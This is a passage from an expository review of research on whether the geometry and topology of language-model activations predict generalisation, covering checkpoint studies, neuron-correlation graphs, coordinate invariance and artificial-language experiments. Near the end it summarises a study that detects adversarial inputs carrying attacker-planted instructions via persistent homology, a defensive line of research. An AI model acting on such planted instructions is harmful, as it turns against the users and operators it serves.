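Ranking the PGDL networks by generalisation gap amounts to ranking them by test accuracy. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* that this does not hold for language models, because they rarely fit their training text perfectly. Suppose one model has a training error of 10% and a gap of 10 points, and another has a training error of 2% and a gap of 15 points. The first has the smaller gap but the higher test error, at 20% against 17%.

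Comparable models are also scarce. Large language models are expensive to train, and public ones differ in training data, size and design all at once. Even perplexity is hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens.

The nearest equivalent to PGDL is probably the pool of 360 Transformers (the standard design for language models) that Yang and colleagues trained to translate German into English. They varied the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth, and added 51 pretrained models from public families. Sixteen of their 28 measures need only the weights. The other 12 need data, but they use output margins or the effect of small changes to the weights, not the shape of hidden activations. Measures based on the size of the weights mostly predicted the generalisation gap well but often misranked the models by translation quality. Going from four to eight layers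 hardly changed the quality, so this pool could not show whether a summary only reflects a network's depth.

Researchers do not appear to have compared convex hulls, cluster separation or persistent homology as predictors of generalisation on any collection of language models, the way they did for image classifiers with PGDL.

### Checkpoints of a single model

A pool of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, takes less compute to build. Checkpoints from one run share their depth, width and training recipe, so these settings can't explain a correlation between shape and performance.

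In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families with public training data. They used prompts whose examples contain a misleading pattern. For instance, the answers to three arithmetic problems are 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, but the correct answer is 8. OLMo3-32B's accuracy on this test was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These swings did not show up in its accuracy on common benchmarks, which stayed stable throughout training.

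Wen and colleagues then tested whether the shape of the activations follows such changes. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the test examples' activations, and let $p_i$ be each eigenvalue's share of the total. Two measures of how many directions the activations use are

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

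Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank and a participation ratio of 4. Two eigenvalues that make up 75% and 25% of the total give 1.75 and 1.6 respectively.

They computed each measure's correlation with the probability of correct answers at every layer and kept the correlation from the best layer. Averaged over 14 datasets, these correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56 across the measures, including some based on gradients. But a random measure reached 0.4 under the same procedure, because choosing the best of many layers inflates the correlation even when a measure is uninformative. The sign of the correlation was also inconsistent. On one dataset, effective rank had a correlation of +0.65 in one layer and −0.67 in another.

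Prediction is difficult partly because a checkpoint may generalise well in one respect and badly in another. Wen and colleagues also used prompts that reverse the usual labels, so the model has to call a positive film review negative. Across checkpoints, accuracy on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and accuracy on sentiment and topic classification was nearly uncorrelated, so no single summary of a checkpoint could predict all of these results.

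Results on intrinsic dimension are more regular. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found dimensions of about 5 to 38 in layers with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The better Llama models had a lower dimension in the last layer, which the paper calls a "weak proxy" for generalisation. *Less is More* (2025) tracked the average local dimension of token activations during training. A sustained drop accompanied better generalisation, while a rise was typical of overfitting. The dimension also dropped in cases of grokking, where test performance jumps long after the model has fitted its training data. Like early stopping, this measure only compares a model with its own earlier states.

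These results agree with the lower dimensions that Ansuini and colleagues found in more accurate image classifiers. They don't strictly contradict Wen and colleagues, because effective rank counts linear directions, which can far outnumber the intrinsic dimension, as the principal components did in VGG-16. But the results would be stronger evidence if the same studies had compared dimension with a random measure.

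### Predicting perplexity from correlations between neurons

The shape of a model's activations also varies with the text it reads. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation between the dimension of a prompt's representations and the surprisal of the model's predictions, the quantity that perplexity averages. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, predict perplexity itself, using functional graphs:

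1. Run a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens through the model and record the activations of all neurons in one layer at every token.
2. Compute the correlation between every pair of neurons over those tokens.
3. Train a probe, a small predictor, to turn the full table of correlations into the perplexity of the text.

They call this table the neural topology, but the method doesn't use persistent homology. For each model, they collected about 10,000 pairs of graph and perplexity, removed the texts with the most extreme perplexities, and held out a fifth of the rest for testing. For comparison, they trained probes on the activations themselves. The results table shows $R^2$ on the held-out texts for linear probes and for probes with a hidden layer.

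| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, hidden layer | Graph, linear | Graph, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The graphs predicted perplexity far better than the activations did. Middle layers worked best, and $R^2$ stayed above 0.6 when the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of connections. These sparser graphs also gave good predictions for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

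These scores measure how well one model handles a given text, not which of two models generalises better. Every graph in a dataset comes from the same model, and Zheng and colleagues train a new probe for each model. The method doesn't save any work either, because the run that produces the correlations also produces the probabilities needed to calculate the perplexity exactly. The result is interesting mainly because it shows that correlations contain information about how well the model handles a text.

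The comparison with activations is also uneven. GPT-2 has 768 neurons per layer, so a probe on average activations gets 768 numbers, while the graph contains 294,528 different correlations. Some of the extra information may be about the text rather than the model's processing of it. For example, correlations are noisier over 256 tokens than over 1,024, so the length of the text can probably be inferred from the graph. Length could help predict perplexity, since models tend to predict later tokens better because they have more context. A useful baseline would predict perplexity from text length and word frequencies alone.

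Another experiment suggests that the graphs do contain a lot of information about the text. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to recognise when graphs from two different models came from the same text. The probes scored 91 for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, where guessing would score 50 and perfect matching 100.

They also set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of each of five Qwen2.5 models to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the neurons with the strongest connections lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest, more than removing the neurons with the highest activations did. This is good evidence that the highly connected neurons matter, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern of correlations, because removing a neuron changes everything that depends on its activation.

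Zheng and colleagues tested the detection of factual errors on 5,918 examples, which paired 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark with true and false answers. Graph probes separated true from false answers up to 9.73% more accurately than methods based on activations. The model processed these answers rather than generating them, so the test measures how well probes recognise false statements more than how well they catch a model's own errors. Each question also has about seven answers, so if the researchers split the data by example rather than by question, nearly every question in the test set also appeared in training.

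### The same model in different coordinates

Comparisons of activation shapes across models face a stronger form of the rescaling problem. If a layer outputs the activation vector $h$, we can replace it with $Mh$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and undo the change with $M^{-1}$ before the next layer. The altered network still computes the same function, although a Transformer's normalisation steps may prevent us from folding the change into its existing weights. Stretching single neurons, as with the mango network, is the special case in which $M$ is diagonal.

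Rescaling neurons preserves their correlations, but a general $M$ also mixes neurons, which changes their correlations. Suppose two neurons have uncorrelated activations $x$ and $y$ with equal variance. If we replace them with $x$ and $x+y$, the next layer can still recover $y$ by subtraction, so no information is lost. But the correlation rises from 0 to 0.71, and the distance between the neurons in a functional graph falls from 1 to 0.29. For a given set of inputs, some choice of $M$ removes all correlations.

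Distances between inputs also change, which changes the Davies-Bouldin index, nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension, persistence diagrams and unadjusted margins. Hull membership, linear separability and the convexity of a class region do not change, because an invertible linear map sends straight lines to straight lines. But the work on convex hulls showed that these yes-or-no properties are often the same for every network.

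Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured how much this matters among ten independently trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not Transformers. He gave them the same texts and computed the distances between their predictions. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token, the Fisher-Rao distance is

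$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a}.$$

The distance between two predictions is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, $\pi$, when no token has a positive probability in both. Calculating it for every pair of texts gives a table of distances for each model. Picozzi compared the tables of different models by rank correlation to see whether the models agree on which texts are close together. He did the same with distances between activations.

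| Distances between texts, computed from | Average agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.88 |
| Activations in a middle layer | 0.62 |
| Activations in the last layer | 0.61 |

When he changed the activation coordinates without changing the predictions, agreement between activations fell steadily, while agreement between outputs stayed the same.

An agreement of 0.62 is still far from zero, so the coordinates that training produces are not arbitrary, and they seem to be partly similar across models. Shape summaries can be meaningful for a single model, or perhaps for models with the same design and training recipe. But between models of different families, a difference in a persistence diagram or a cluster index may come entirely from the coordinates rather than from what the models have learned.

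Picozzi's approach suggests a remedy, which is to measure a movement in activation space by its effect on the output. For a small change $\delta$ to the activations, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions (a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed) is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^{\top} H J.$$

$J$ describes how the final hidden layer responds to the change, and $H$ how the probabilities respond to the final hidden layer. A change of coordinates alters both $\delta$ and $G$, but the effects cancel. In 99 tests on 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000. One could compute clusters or persistence diagrams from such distances.

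However, such summaries of output geometry might only reflect how well a model predicts text, which perplexity already measures more simply. Two models that both predict text very well must have similar outputs, so their output distances must be similar too. Picozzi did not test whether output geometry predicts generalisation once perplexity is known.

### Categories that form and dissolve during training

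Researchers know the true rules of an artificial language, so they can distinguish learning the rules from memorising examples. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language with 250 tokens in five categories of 50, called M, N, P, Q and U. An N token always follows an M token, and a Q token always follows a P token. U tokens fill the other positions. Each of the 5,000 possible MN and PQ pairs appears exactly once in the data, and a tenth of all sequences are held out for testing. A model can therefore predict an unseen pair only if it has learned the categories.

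They studied the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. These are weights, not hidden-layer activations. At each checkpoint, they drew a line from the centre of the M embeddings to the centre of the P embeddings and placed 200 artificial tokens along it. They inserted each one into 128 contexts and recorded how much probability the model gave to N and Q tokens next. The method resembles the Euclidean convexity score of Tětková and colleagues, but follows one line between two categories.

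| Embedding coordinates | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Smooth change from N to Q by iteration 550 | Stable up to iteration 5,000, where training ended |
| 32 | Visible by 400, strong by 700 | Weaker but still present by 500,000 |
| 128 | Present by 300 | Damaged by 76,000, later destroyed |

By the end of training, the largest model gave N tokens very little probability even when the preceding embedding was the exact centre of the M embeddings. It still gave them a high, though reduced, probability after real M tokens in unseen pairs. The centre of a set of points lies inside its convex hull, so the region that the model treated as M was no longer convex. Wang and colleagues conclude that early training shapes the whole embedding space, while later training affects only the space around tokens that the model has seen.

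Some of the difference between model sizes may come from dimension alone. If 50 points lie at distance 1 from the origin in random directions, their centre is only about 0.14 from the origin, and in many dimensions that is far from all of them. In 8 dimensions, 50 tokens are much more crowded, and their centre is likely to be near some of them. The smallest model also trained for only a hundredth as long as the others. The change over time within the largest model is better evidence than the comparison between sizes, since the model's dimension stayed the same.

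A second grammar gave a clean measure of memorisation. Its sentences have six tokens from categories of ten, in one of two possible orders. A model that gives all 60 tokens equal probability needs $6\log_2 60 = 35.44$ bits to encode a sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs $\log_2(2 \times 10^6) = 20.93$. A model can average fewer bits than that on training sentences only by memorising which sentences appeared. In all three models tested, the bits for training and unseen sentences fell together at first. The two larger models later went below 20.93 bits on training sentences and needed more bits on unseen ones than before.

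The difference in bits between unseen and training sentences is a natural generalisation gap for language models. Wang and colleagues measured this gap on one of their two grammars and the embedding geometry on the other, so they did not test whether the geometry predicts the gap. Many small models trained on one such grammar would be a substitute for PGDL that needs little compute.

### Persistent homology for detecting unusual inputs

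Most topological work on language models has aims other than predicting generalisation, and it uses different point clouds. In *TIPS* (2026), a paper on ill-posed questions, each point is one token of a question at a chosen layer. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), each point is an attention head, a component that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the cloud describes a single response.

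In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) represented each input as a point whose coordinates are the activations of its last token. They compared normal inputs with adversarial ones, which contain instructions planted by an attacker, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of each kind, with 4,096 inputs per sample, computed persistence diagrams in dimensions 0 and 1, and summarised each sample's diagrams in 41 numbers. They removed numbers that largely repeated others, then trained a simple classifier on the rest to distinguish normal samples from adversarial ones.

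For Mistral 7B, the classifier made no errors at any of the five layers shown. A linear method applied to the raw activations of single inputs was 99.5% accurate at the first layer and 100% accurate at the other four. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods separate the inputs well, and present the topology as a way to understand how the inputs differ.

The comparison gives the topological method an advantage, because its classifier uses 4,096 inputs for each classification. Suppose one activation differs between the groups by only a tenth of its standard deviation. The best threshold would then classify single inputs correctly 52% of the time. Applied to averages over 4,096 inputs, the same threshold would be right about 99.9% of the time. A system that has to check inputs one by one needs a method that can classify single inputs reliably. The linear method comes close to this,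 while the topological method is not applied to single inputs.

The most important of the 41 numbers was the average death in dimension 0, which was higher for adversarial inputs, meaning that their activations were further apart. These activations also formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. As with correlations between neurons, nearest-neighbour distances would probably capture much of this without any topology. The difference may come partly from the content of the inputs, since the planted instructions came from several different collections.

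*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses the same kind of 41-number summary to track a model through training, and also tracks how often the model refuses requests. At each checkpoint, the method draws 64 samples of 160 prompts each from a pool of 250. Two samples share about 102 prompts on average, so the 64 diagrams are far from independent. Treating them as independent would make small differences look more certain than they are.

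Topology can also help decide which layers a model needs. Fay and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Gardinazzi and co-workers that tracks topological features from one layer to the next and uses the similarity between layers to choose which to remove. The obvious baseline is to skip each layer in turn and measure the rise in perplexity, which takes 32 runs over a sample of text for a 32-layer model.
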